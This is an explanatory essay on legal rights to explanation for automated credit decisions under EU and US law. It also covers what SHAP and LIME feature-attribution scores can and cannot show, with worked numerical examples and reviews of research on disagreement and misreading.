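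A company must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to someone's data, in a concise and intelligible form, so that the person can understand which data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation is concise and intelligible enough to meet this standard. The company must explain the system even if it is complicated. If the bank sent the applicant a file containing all its decision trees, it would still have broken the law, even though it had disclosed the algorithm. The scoring table might be acceptable, since it is short and anyone can follow it, although the Court didn't consider such an example.

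The Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in the personal data would have led to a different result. This is essentially a counterfactual explanation, although the judgment does not use the term.

The words "actually applied" amount to a legal requirement that the explanation be faithful. The statement about equal weighting, though plausible, was incomplete if it accompanied a favourable score. The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it reached the result of the "actual" profiling, and that the right also covered any difference between that result and the one it had communicated.

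A company also cannot refuse simply by saying that its method is secret. It has to give the information it claims is protected to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The 2025 judgment bars national laws that, as a general rule, deny access whenever a trade secret is involved. Górski (2026) recounts in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that, before this judgment, an Amsterdam appeal court required a company to disclose only the overall weights it used across all cases, and an Austrian court took a similar view. That view would be hard to reconcile with the 2025 judgment, under which the right covers both the mechanism and its result for the individual.

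### Consumer credit and high-risk AI

Since 20 November 2026, consumers in the EU have also had rights under Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive. When a lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data, consumers can ask for human intervention and for a clear and comprehensible explanation that includes the logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects on the decision. They can also express a view and request a review of the assessment and the decision.

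The directive covers more cases than the GDPR because, as Górski points out, automated processing only has to be "involved", whereas the GDPR right requires a decision based "solely" on it. The Court of Justice had already broadened the meaning of "solely" in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, which treated an agency's credit score as a decision in its own right if the lender draws strongly on it. If a loan officer at the bank looks at the model's prediction and then makes up their own mind, the applicant might have no right to an explanation under the GDPR but would still have one under the directive. Górski objects that the content of the explanation "remains anything but clear", since "logic" might range from a note that the lender used AI to a full set of formulas.

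The EU's AI Act contains two relevant articles, which benefit different people. Article 13 concerns the relationship between the provider that develops a high-risk system and the deployer that uses it. The provider has to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly. In the loan example, the software supplier owes this to the bank, and the applicant gets nothing from it directly. (The Act attaches "interpret" to outputs, as NIST does, while its preamble treats explainability as one part of transparency.)

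Article 86 does give affected people the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. They must believe that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects and be based on the output of a system in one of the Act's listed high-risk areas. *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog post, lists recruitment, creditworthiness, and pricing for life and health insurance among these areas. A job applicant could ask for an explanation after a recruiter rejected them based on a software ranking, even if the recruiter made the final decision.

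A refused borrower probably can't demand an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, even though credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive applies instead for loans.

BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumers' organisation, argues that the GDPR's understanding of the right to explanation also applies to the AI Act. The Court's reasoning about intelligible explanations would then apply to Article 86. BEUC also wants EU guidelines that tie explanations to enforcement and redress, so it evidently doesn't think the Act's text alone will be enough.

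### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law requires something narrower of lenders. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or say that the applicant can request them. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards. The official commentary on the regulation adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

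For the bank's applicant, "debt too high in relation to income" and "late payments on record" would be the right kind of reasons. The bank need not explain in its letter that the model combines several hundred trees, or how much lower the debt would have had to be for approval. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar Reserve Bank of India rule, which requires lenders to state in writing the main reason or reasons for rejecting a loan application.

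Even with a simple scoring table, someone has to decide which reasons are the principal ones. The American commentary allows more than one method. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just qualified, or with the average for all applicants. The bank's applicant earned 10 points for account age, 15 for debt ratio, 5 for late payments and 20 for accounts in good standing. If people who only just qualified averaged 11, 24, 12 and 14 points on those factors, the applicant's largest shortfalls would be in debt ratio (9 points) and late payments (7). If all applicants averaged 22, 19, 13 and 17, the largest shortfalls would be in account age (12) and late payments (8). The main reason in the letter would therefore depend on the method, even though the model, the applicant and the decision are the same. American lenders faced this problem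 long before SHAP existed, and Google Cloud describes the same problem when it warns that feature scores depend on the baseline.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, applied these rules to AI in circulars issued in 2022 and 2023. It said that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons even when they use complex algorithms. It also said that they can't pick the closest item from the regulation's sample form if that item doesn't reflect the real reason. The circulars are guidance, which the agency can withdraw, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the regulation itself.

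### Would the bank's list be enough?

The last column of the table covers the case where the bank sends its applicant only the list of feature scores from the opening example. No court has ruled on exactly this case, so the column is an interpretation of the texts.

| Duty | Who owes it to whom | What the recipient should get | Is the bare list enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Whoever is responsible for the automated decision, to the person affected | The procedure and principles actually applied, in an intelligible form | Probably not |
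| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Lender to consumer, on request | A clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic, risks, significance and effects of the automated processing | Probably not |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider to deployer | Enough to interpret the output and use it properly | Not without instructions |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to the person affected | The AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | No, because it omits the system's role |
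| US Regulation B | Lender to refused applicant | The specific principal reasons | Nearly, once the lender puts it into words |

The list meets part of the GDPR's requirement, since it shows the applicant which data the model used. But few applicants would know what a score of −0.31 for debt ratio measures, and the list doesn't describe a procedure. The bank would be safer explaining in a few sentences that it compared the application with the records of past borrowers, that the 45 percent debt ratio and the three late payments counted most against the applicant, and that a ratio below 30 percent would have led to approval. The feature scores could help the bank write the part about the debt ratio and late payments, but it would need a separate counterfactual search to find the 30 percent threshold.

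The phrase "actually applied" also raises a problem for scores calculated on a surrogate model, as in Microsoft's tool for tables of data, because the surrogate did not make the decision. The Court of Justice did not address surrogates, so future cases will have to settle how closely a surrogate must approximate the original model. American lenders face much the same question, because the reasons they give must accurately describe the factors they considered.

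*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) is more favorable to feature scores. It rated explanation methods from 1 to 5 on several properties and weighted the ratings by the Act's requirements. SHAP, which produces feature scores, was among the best for faithfulness under Articles 13, 14 and 86, and for robustness under Article 86. Decision trees and Anchors, a method that produces short if-then rules, scored highest on simplicity. The paper acknowledges that its ratings are ordinal and depend on context. Such a ranking can help a company choose among methods, but even the best-ranked method may not meet the legal requirements.

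### The critics of 2026

Several critics argue that the whole approach is mistaken. Górski calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", meaning that a company can formally comply with a transparency rule and leave the consumer no better off. Górski argues that developers created these methods to improve their own models, and that the output doesn't give borrowers knowledge they can act on. Górski wants lenders to give a justification instead, which would connect the facts of the case to the relevant legal and contractual provisions in an argument that the consumer and a supervisor can follow.

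The argument rests on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they defend it. We ask a judge for reasons that others can examine. We don't ask for a record of the neurons that fired while the judge decided the case, Górski writes, yet explanation methods often offer something of that kind. A court also can't justify its judgment merely by noting that an expert witness said so, and Górski thinks a bank should not be able to justify a decision merely by citing a credit score.

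Górski cites studies, including some of his own, as evidence that technical explanations confuse people. In these studies, lawyers looked at outputs from methods such as LIME and SHAP. The lawyers were unsure what to make of passages with the influential words highlighted, which were unlike anything they normally worked with. This is a fair warning, but a lawyer reading highlighted text is in a different position from a borrower who reads that late payments counted against them.

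Miller distinguishes explaining a decision from justifying it, and the proposal's more serious weakness is that a bank can write a sound justification for a refusal that its model made on other grounds. Górski gives an example in which a feature attribution shows that an applicant's age contributed 40 percent towards a rejection, which he notes could support a discrimination claim. A bank asked to justify the same refusal would have a reason to write about income and debts instead. Górski suggests that language models could eventually draft the justifications, constrained by a layer of logical rules, and concedes that such models invent things. His paper discusses the SCHUFA judgment but not *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, whose requirement to explain the principles "actually applied" would rule out a justification that hid the real basis of the decision. The sensible reading is that a lender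 must give both a faithful account of which factors counted and an argument that it was proper to use them.

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) accept that explanations should help people contest decisions, but question whether the usual methods can do it. They distinguish contesting a decision from what researchers call recourse. A rejected loan applicant seeking recourse accepts the refusal and wants to know what would get the loan approved, such as paying off a debt, while an applicant contesting the refusal believes the bank got it wrong.

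The bank could be wrong in two senses. It wants to lend to people who will repay, so refusing someone who would have repaid is a mistake by its own principles. But nobody can know in advance who will repay, so the bank sets a threshold, τ, and lends when the probability of repayment given the applicant's features, p(x), is above it. Its model only estimates that probability, from records that may contain errors. A refusal is therefore also wrong, in a weaker sense, if p(x) is above τ but the model's estimate is below it.

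Now suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved the applicant's chances. Freiesleben and colleagues show that this odd result doesn't prove the decision was bad, though the applicant might think it does. If the applicant is right that a larger loan shouldn't help, the model is inaccurate for some cases similar to theirs, but it may still be right about this one. Counterfactuals and Anchors can likewise reveal a wrong decision in a similar case without establishing that the applicant's own was wrong.

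They propose that the bank would have grounds to reverse its decision if there were evidence that other models, equally well supported by the data, would have approved the loan, that the model never considered some important information, or that the applicant's record contained an error. For example, if one of the three late payments belonged to somebody else, and removing it lifted the estimate above the threshold, the bank should reverse its decision by its own standards. EU law already helps people find such errors. The Court of Justice confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a separate part of Article 15 lets people check the accuracy of their data.

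An applicant who wants to dispute a refusal has to know which records to check. If a list of feature scores puts late payments near the top, the applicant can start with the payment record. The scores can help in the dispute, but they don't settle it, because they don't show that the refusal was wrong.

How damaging the result is depends on how much an explanation has to prove. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving people information they can use to demand that a decision be revoked. To be compelling enough, the information only has to show a serious possibility of error, so that the decision-maker ought to start a review. Evidence that the model goes wrong on similar applicants could meet this standard, though not the stricter one that Freiesleben and colleagues apply. The lower standard also fits the Consumer Credit Directive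 quite well, since the directive entitles a borrower to request a review without first proving that the lender made a mistake.

The counterfactual that the Court of Justice suggested may not show an applicant which other changes would bring approval. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that, for a sufficiently complex model, an ordinary counterfactual reveals the result at one point and nothing reliable about any other. An applicant who learns that a debt ratio of 29 percent would have brought approval could lower it to 28 percent and be refused again. A counterfactual is more informative if it is guaranteed to be the smallest change that alters the result, because the applicant then knows that no smaller change would bring approval. The software that companies use searches for a nearby change but doesn't guarantee that it is the smallest.

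According to SmarterArticles, a systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber (2026) found that most academic work trying to connect the EU right with explanation methods fails to do so. *An Uninterpretable Right* goes further and calls rights to explanation a "reassuring but ultimately misleading response" to a mismatch between legal and machine reasoning. That seems too strong for a case like CK's, where the right exposed a contradiction between a favourable score and an unfavourable decision and obliged the company to account for it. Nobody could have demanded that account if the law had required only an explanation that sounded reasonable.

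## What does a feature-attribution score show, and what does it not show?

A SHAP score measures how much one input contributed to the gap between a model's result for one case and its average result, under a particular rule for dividing that gap among the inputs. The score alone doesn't show how changing the input would affect the result, whether the input is a cause in the real world, or whether the model is accurate or fair, and it isn't necessarily the only correct account of the prediction. People can easily misread it in any of these ways. Two small models with two inputs each are enough to demonstrate these limits.

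### How SHAP divides a prediction

If we know nothing about an applicant, our best guess at the model's score is the average over all applicants. We then learn the applicant's features one at a time, update the expected score after each one, and credit the change to that feature. The size of the change can depend on the order, so a feature's Shapley value is its average change over every possible order.

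In symbols, let n be the number of features and v(S) the expected score when we know only the features in the set S. The score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the update when we add i to what we know. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, both weights are one half. With 40 features, the sum for each one has about 550 billion terms, which is why the software usually approximates it.

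*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and proved that only one way of dividing the gap between a model's output and a baseline output has all three of these properties: the scores add up to the gap, an absent input gets zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input counts for more.

Suppose a bank's model scores people on whether they have a steady income (A) and whether they have savings (B). It gives 20 to people with neither and 60 to everyone else, and the bank approves anyone with 50 or more. Half the population has a steady income and, independently, half has savings, so the average score is (20 + 60 + 60 + 60) / 4 = 50.

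For an applicant with neither steady income nor savings, the expected score starts at 50. It falls to 40 when we learn that the applicant has no steady income, because half of such people have savings and score 60 while the other half score 20. It falls to 20 when we learn that the applicant has no savings either. For an applicant with both, the first fact we learn raises the expected score from 50 to 60, and the second doesn't change it.

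| Applicant | Order of learning | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has neither | A, then B | 40 − 50 = −10 | 20 − 40 = −20 |
| Has neither | B, then A | 20 − 40 = −20 | 40 − 50 = −10 |
| Has neither | Average (the SHAP score) | −15 | −15 |
| Has both | A, then B | 60 − 50 = +10 | 60 − 60 = 0 |
| Has both | B, then A | 60 − 60 = 0 | 60 − 50 = +10 |
| Has both | Average (the SHAP score) | +5 | +5 |

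The arithmetic is right in both cases: −30 is the gap between 20 and 50, and +10 is the gap between 60 and 50.

### The effect of changing an input

An applicant with neither a steady income nor savings would gain 40 points, enough for approval, by acquiring either one. But if this applicant sees −15 next to "steady income", they will probably conclude that a steady job would add only 15 points, bringing the total to 35, which is still a refusal. An applicant with both would stay at 60 after losing the savings, but might conclude that the loss would lower the total by 5. An applicant with a steady income and no savings gets +15 for income and −5 for savings, but acquiring savings would not change the total.

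The scores fail here because they average over several comparisons, most of which are irrelevant to the applicant's choice. To find out how a steady income would change the model's output, the bank can change only that entry and run the model again.

Even a model that is easy to follow has this problem. For the bank's original scoring table, SHAP compares the applicant with the average applicant, as American lenders may do when choosing which reasons to give. Using the earlier averages for all applicants, SHAP gives the refused applicant −12 for account age and only −4 for debt ratio. Yet bringing the debt ratio below 30 percent would add 15 points and turn the refusal into an approval.

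### When the inputs are correlated

In the example with income and savings, the two features were independent. When features are correlated, "the expected score when we know only the features in S" has more than one meaning, and the SHAP values depend on which one is used.

Suppose another model gives 100 to anyone with a steady income (A) and 0 to everyone else. Its data include whether the person lives in a certain postcode area (C), but the model never uses this. Half the population has a steady income. Of these people, 80 percent live in the area, compared with 20 percent of everyone else. So half the population lives in the area, and 80 percent of the area's residents have a steady income.

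In this example, a model gives every applicant with a steady income a score of 100, whatever their postcode, and the average score across the population is 50. For an applicant who has a steady income and lives in a particular area, the two versions of SHAP differ only in the expected score when only the postcode is known. The interventional version draws incomes from the whole population, ignoring the link between income and postcode, which gives an expected score of 50. The conditional version averages over the people who live in the area, 80% of whom have a steady income, which gives 0.8 × 100 = 80.

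| Version | Order of learning | Credit to income (A) | Credit to postcode (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | A, then C | 100 − 50 = 50 | 100 − 100 = 0 |
| Interventional | C, then A | 100 − 50 = 50 | 50 − 50 = 0 |
| Interventional | Average | 50 | 0 |
| Conditional | A, then C | 100 − 50 = 50 | 100 − 100 = 0 |
| Conditional | C, then A | 100 − 80 = 20 | 80 − 50 = 30 |
| Conditional | Average | 35 | 15 |

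The conditional version gives 15 points to the postcode, which the model never uses. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses almost the same example to argue that conditional scores mislead. Others see crediting the postcode as an advantage, because knowing it helps someone predict the model's output. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither version is right in general and that the choice depends on the application.

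Specialists still disagree about which version should be the default. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for nearly everything, while Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional one in risk management. Aas and colleagues object that the interventional version runs the model on combinations of features that never occur in the data, and can inflate the scores of highly correlated features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that the conditional version has a practical drawback too, because it requires modeling how all the features are related.

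Lundberg and Lee's original paper is a source of confusion because it defines SHAP values with conditional expectations, then simplifies the calculation by assuming that the features are independent, which produces the interventional version. A bank employee could read the definition of one version and use software that calculates the other.

### Causes, accuracy and fairness

A score of 15 for the postcode doesn't mean that moving house would help. Given Google Cloud's warning, the interventional score of 50 for steady income doesn't show that income matters in the real world either, because the model may have learned a pattern that occurs only by chance in its training data.

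*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, describes a classifier trained to tell whether messages came from a discussion group about Christianity or one about atheism. It was right on 94 percent of messages outside its training data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in the messages' headers. That word occurred in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were from the atheism group. The explanation was correct about the classifier, but it does not show that atheists favor the word "Posting".

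The same example shows why a score doesn't show whether a model is accurate. The Shapley formula uses the model's outputs and doesn't use data on who actually repaid. If the bank accidentally swapped "repaid" and "defaulted" in its records and trained a model on them, the SHAP scores for that model's predictions would still add up exactly.

Attribution scores are easier to misread on fairness, because they look relevant to it. In a version of the postcode example with the same numbers but the features swapped, the model gives 100 to people who live in a favoured area and 0 to everyone else. Because the model ignores ethnicity, the interventional score for ethnicity is 0 for every applicant. But 80 percent of one ethnic group lives in the area, against 20 percent of another, so the bank approves 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second.

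The conditional version would give ethnicity a score here, but it divides the credit according to how the features are correlated. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that sharing credit between a protected characteristic and its proxies can hide discrimination. It also describes deliberate deception, in which a company shows the explanation software a harmless substitute for a biased model. It argues that auditors who rely on post-hoc methods may find some unfairness but can't certify that there is none. Researchers still build audits on these scores. For example, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) tests a tool called the Equal Treatment Inspector with both versions of SHAP.

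### LIME and the choice of neighbourhood

Lundberg and Lee's theorem says that "only one possible explanation model" has their three properties, which makes it tempting to think that SHAP gives the only correct answer. But the result is unique only after someone has chosen what v(S) means. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a catalogue of four different "Shapley values" for explaining models, and LIME does not use Shapley values at all. It works as follows:

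1. Describe the applicant in simple terms. For numbers, the version for tables uses ranges, such as a debt ratio between 40 and 50 percent.
2. Invent a large number of similar applicants by altering the features at random.
3. Run the bank's model on each of them.
4. Give each invented applicant a weight that shrinks with distance from the real one. In the original paper the weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ is the kernel width, so an invented applicant at distance σ counts for 37 percent and one at twice that distance for 2 percent.
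5. Fit a simple weighted formula, usually a linear one with only a few features, to the model's answers. Its coefficients are the LIME scores.

LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g reproduces the original model f under the weights π, and Ω penalises complexity. The scores therefore describe a straight-line approximation of the model in a neighbourhood of the applicant, and whoever sets σ decides how large that neighbourhood is.

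Suppose the model gives 60 to anyone whose debt ratio is below 30 percent and 20 to everyone else, and the applicant's ratio is 45 percent. For simplicity, give all the invented applicants equal weight. In a small neighbourhood, with ratios of 40, 45 and 50 percent, the model gives 20 every time, so the fitted line is flat and the debt ratio scores 0, even though debt matters to the model. In a larger neighbourhood, with ratios of 25, 35, 45, 55 and 65 percent, the model gives 60, 20, 20, 20 and 20, and the best-fitting line falls by 0.8 points for every percentage point of debt. That slope suggests that reducing the ratio from 45 to 35 percent would gain the applicant 8 points, but the model would still give 20.

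Gaudel et al. (2022), in *s-LIME*, found something similar when they used different widths to explain a real model, a random forest, classifying the same wine. At a width of 0.1, LIME's coefficients were all zero. LIME's standard width for tables is 0.75, which they note comes "with no further explanation". With a large neighbourhood, the line may no longer match the model near the case being explained, as *OptiLIME* (2020) illustrates with a wavy curve. *Green LIME* (2025) says that choosing a reasonable width is difficult, if not impossible, when nobody knows the shape of the model, which is when people want an explanation.

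The choice of neighbourhood size matters most for borderline applicants. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022) uses an artificial model in which one class lies in a band between two regions of another. Far from the boundary, scores are stable across small and large neighbourhoods, but close to it they vary greatly.

Because LIME generates its made-up applicants at random, its scores can also change when someone runs it again. *Green LIME* calls this the most frequent criticism of the method. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured this variation while testing the effect of sorting numerical features into bins. With five or more bins, the effect on LIME's scores was no larger than the variation between two runs on the same data. The effect on SHAP was clearer. With three bins of equal width, about 5 percent of the total attribution typically shifted between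 features, enough to reorder those in the middle of the ranking, even when the prediction barely changed. The top of the ranking stayed the same throughout, so the shifts would not affect someone who reads only the first three features.

In the binning experiment, conditions that gave different LIME scores had lines that fit almost equally well, so checking the fit would not have helped much in choosing between the explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues' suggestion to show users an estimate of the fit is still sensible.

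### The disagreement problem

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) examines how often explanation methods contradict one another in practice. The researchers first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed. One described a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

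Nearly all of them (24) thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They worried instead about whether the methods picked the same top features (21 people), gave them the same signs (19) and put them in the same order (18). The researchers turned these concerns into six measures of agreement and used them to compare six methods. These were LIME, a version of SHAP called KernelSHAP, and four methods based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input.

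In one test, six attribution methods ranked the importance of the seven features used by a neural network trained on records of 4,937 criminal defendants. In 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings were negatively correlated for more than one defendant, meaning that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Agreement was generally worse on German credit data with 20 features. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same positions. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked regions very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods' rankings of individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

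The six methods measure different things, so they can all be correct even when their results disagree. In the income and savings example, a method that changes one input at a time would give +40 for steady income where SHAP gives −15, and both numbers would be correct. But the charts look the same, and a data scientist who compares them may not know what each one measures.

The researchers then showed 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP 66.7 percent of the time and Gradient × Input only 7 percent. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how new it was, and about a third were that one explanation matched the person's intuition better. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations, which, as Jacovi and Goldberg warned, need not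 be faithful.

The paper's best-known figure is that in 86 percent of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule of thumb or did not know how to resolve disagreements between explanations. It comes from the 14 participants who said they met such disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules, five had no method, and two proposed measuring how faithful the explanations were. The finding is believable because the field has no agreed test, but 14 people are too few to support a precise percentage.

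*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree. This would make the explanations less confusing for data scientists, but agreement is not evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model, because two methods can be wrong in the same way.

### What the scores cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, proved that the problem in the income and savings example is general. Its theorem covers any method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the gap between the result and the average. It is linear if, when a model simply adds up separate contributions, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties.

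A model with a single feature shows how the proof works. Completeness requires the score to equal the applicant's result minus the average result. If the average is 50 and an applicant with a debt ratio of 45 percent gets 40, the score is −10. It is −10 whether the model's curve is rising or falling at 45 percent, because neither number depends on the slope. With more features, changing the model's behaviour far from the applicant can likewise give the score any value, while the behaviour near the applicant stays the same.

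According to the theorem, when models can be moderately complex, as neural networks are, no rule based only on such scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing about how the model behaves near the applicant. Suppose someone uses the score to decide whether more income would raise or lower the result. Their rule has one worst-case accuracy for models where more income raises the result and another for models where it lowers the result. The two can't add up to more than 100 percent, which a coin toss already achieves with 50 percent for each.

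This result describes a worst case, and the scores might be more informative on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval, and tested whether the scores showed which way to change a feature to raise the output and which features the output was sensitive to. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, probably because they depend on how the model behaves near the case being explained, but every method was close to random guessing on images.

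Linear models are an exception, since the usual methods recover their behaviour exactly. For other models, the researchers recommend deciding what to find out and then running the model on many altered inputs. In one of their calculations, about 20,000 runs were enough to test a well-behaved model for sensitivity to any of ten features, catching over 90 percent of real cases with no false alarms. A bank could do this easily, but an applicant usually can't run the bank's model.

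*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* examines whether an explanation, given alongside a prediction, rules out anything about the model's results for other people. For decision trees of unlimited depth, exact SHAP scores rule out nothing. The scores depend only on the model's overall average and its results for people who share at least one exact feature value with the person whose prediction is being explained. A deep enough tree can give any results to any finite list of other people without changing those quantities. Collecting any finite number of explanations doesn't help.

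SHAP scores become informative if the recipient knows that the tree's depth is limited, so a bank could make its explanations more useful by also saying how complex its model is. The result covers only what the recipient can conclude with certainty, not whether the scores make some conclusions more probable.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) criticises the Shapley formula's use of averages. One of its example models has two yes-or-no features. If feature 1 is present, the output is 1 regardless of feature 2. If feature 1 is absent, the output is 1.5 with feature 2 and −0.5 without it. When both features are present, feature 1 alone guarantees the output, yet SHAP gives it a score of 0 and gives feature 2 a score of 0.25. Feature 1 scores 0 because learning its value before feature 2's raises the expected output by 0.25, learning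 it afterwards lowers the expected output by 0.25, and SHAP averages the two changes.

They propose replacing the average with a logical test that gives a set of features a value of 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. Feature 1 then gets all the credit. They compared the new rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets and reported "essentially no correlation". This overstates their results, because the average overlap ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers to 0 on images of handwritten digits.

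The corrected scores do identify which features guarantee a result, but they don't predict the effect of a change either. In the income and savings example, each feature scores 0.5 both for the applicant who has neither and for the applicant who has both, even though the first would be approved after gaining one and the second would still be approved after losing one.

A feature ranking can also change when a bank retrains its model. Income and debt ratio are often strongly correlated, so one model may rely mainly on income while another, equally accurate and trained on the same records, relies mainly on debt ratio. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when features are correlated in this way, no ranking can at once be faithful to each model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in a definite order. They surveyed 77 public datasets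 and found unstable rankings in 68 percent. They recommend averaging the SHAP scores of at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the models' rankings differ.

That is good advice for an analyst who wants to know which features matter in the data. It is less suitable for a refused applicant, because only one of those 25 models made the decision, and European law requires an account of the principles "actually applied". The scores may be right about that model, but they are too unstable for a lender to present as facts about what determines creditworthiness.

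### What the scores are good for

Defenders of these methods can point to the atheism classifier. It was 94 percent accurate, but a glance at LIME's list of words was enough to see that something was wrong with it. Ribeiro and colleagues also mention a medical dataset in which patients' ID numbers were strongly correlated with the diagnosis. That would be very hard to spot in the raw data but easy if the ID number appeared at the top of an explanation. In their experiments, people without expertise in machine learning used LIME to pick the classifier that would work better on new data, and to improve a bad one by removing misleading words.

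Most of the criticism does not rule out these uses, because the score only suggests what to check. An engineer who suspects the word "Posting" can delete it from the messages and see whether the predictions change. A false lead wastes only a few minutes. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* says that its theorems do not make explanations useless for exploring data or debugging code, and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks.

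Some researchers offer a weaker defence of SHAP, citing its contribution to discoveries in leading journals and the more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper. Létoffé and colleagues, who quote this defence, reply that "rigor cannot be established by popularity" and want scientists to reassess the main conclusions of work that relied on SHAP. The citation count measures how many people find the method useful, but not how many of them interpreted the scores correctly.

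In interventional SHAP, a feature that the model never uses gets a score of zero, because every update in the Shapley formula is zero. A nonzero score, if computed exactly, therefore proves that the model uses the feature somewhere, which is useful to someone who has found ethnicity or a patient's ID number on the list. A score of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature, as feature 1 in Létoffé and colleagues' example shows. To rule out that a model uses ethnicity, someone would have to check the model itself, or vary the ethnicity in many applications and see whether any result changes.

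## How often do readers misread explanations or trust them too much?

In experiments, misreading is common even among people who build models professionally. In a survey of 197 data scientists, fewer than 6 percent could accurately describe what the scores on a chart measured, but about two-thirds rated the model ready to deploy. The evidence on overtrust is more mixed, because explanations sometimes help people notice bad advice and sometimes make them more willing to follow it.

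Suppose a loan officer at the bank sees −0.31 next to "debt ratio" and concludes that a lower ratio would raise the result by exactly that much. This is a misreading, because a SHAP score doesn't give the effect of a change. Another officer might read every score correctly but overtrust the model, confirming the refusal without opening the file because they assume a model with such a detailed chart must be sound. Researchers usually measure misreading by asking questions with known answers, and overtrust by checking whether people rely on a model when it is wrong. The figures come from researchers' exercises, so they don't show how often either mistake happens in ordinary work.

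### Data scientists and planted faults

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether explanation tools help data scientists find the problems they meet in their jobs. They interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about these problems, then built an exercise around six of the problems for 11 other people. Each of the 11 received census records from 1994, a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, charts explaining the model, and a printed tutorial. Five had SHAP charts for a black-box model. The other six had a generalized additive model (GAM), an interpretable model that gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results, so a reader can look up what each feature contributed.

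To create one of the faults, the researchers replaced the real age with 38, the average, for 10 percent of the people who earned more than $50,000. Missing values are often filled in with the average like this. The model learned that 38-year-olds were unusually likely to be well paid, and a spike appeared at 38 on the age chart. Someone using the chart as its designers intended would wonder what was special about 38 and go back to the data.

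| Problem | How it appeared in the exercise | People who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Data that change over time | A question about whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 |
| Too few cases to debug from | A request for improvements based on 20 misclassified people | 8 |
| Missing values | The false age of 38 | 4 |
| Redundant features | Two features that both recorded education | 3 |
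| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours sorted into four arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| Duplicate values | Three different names for federal employment | 1 |

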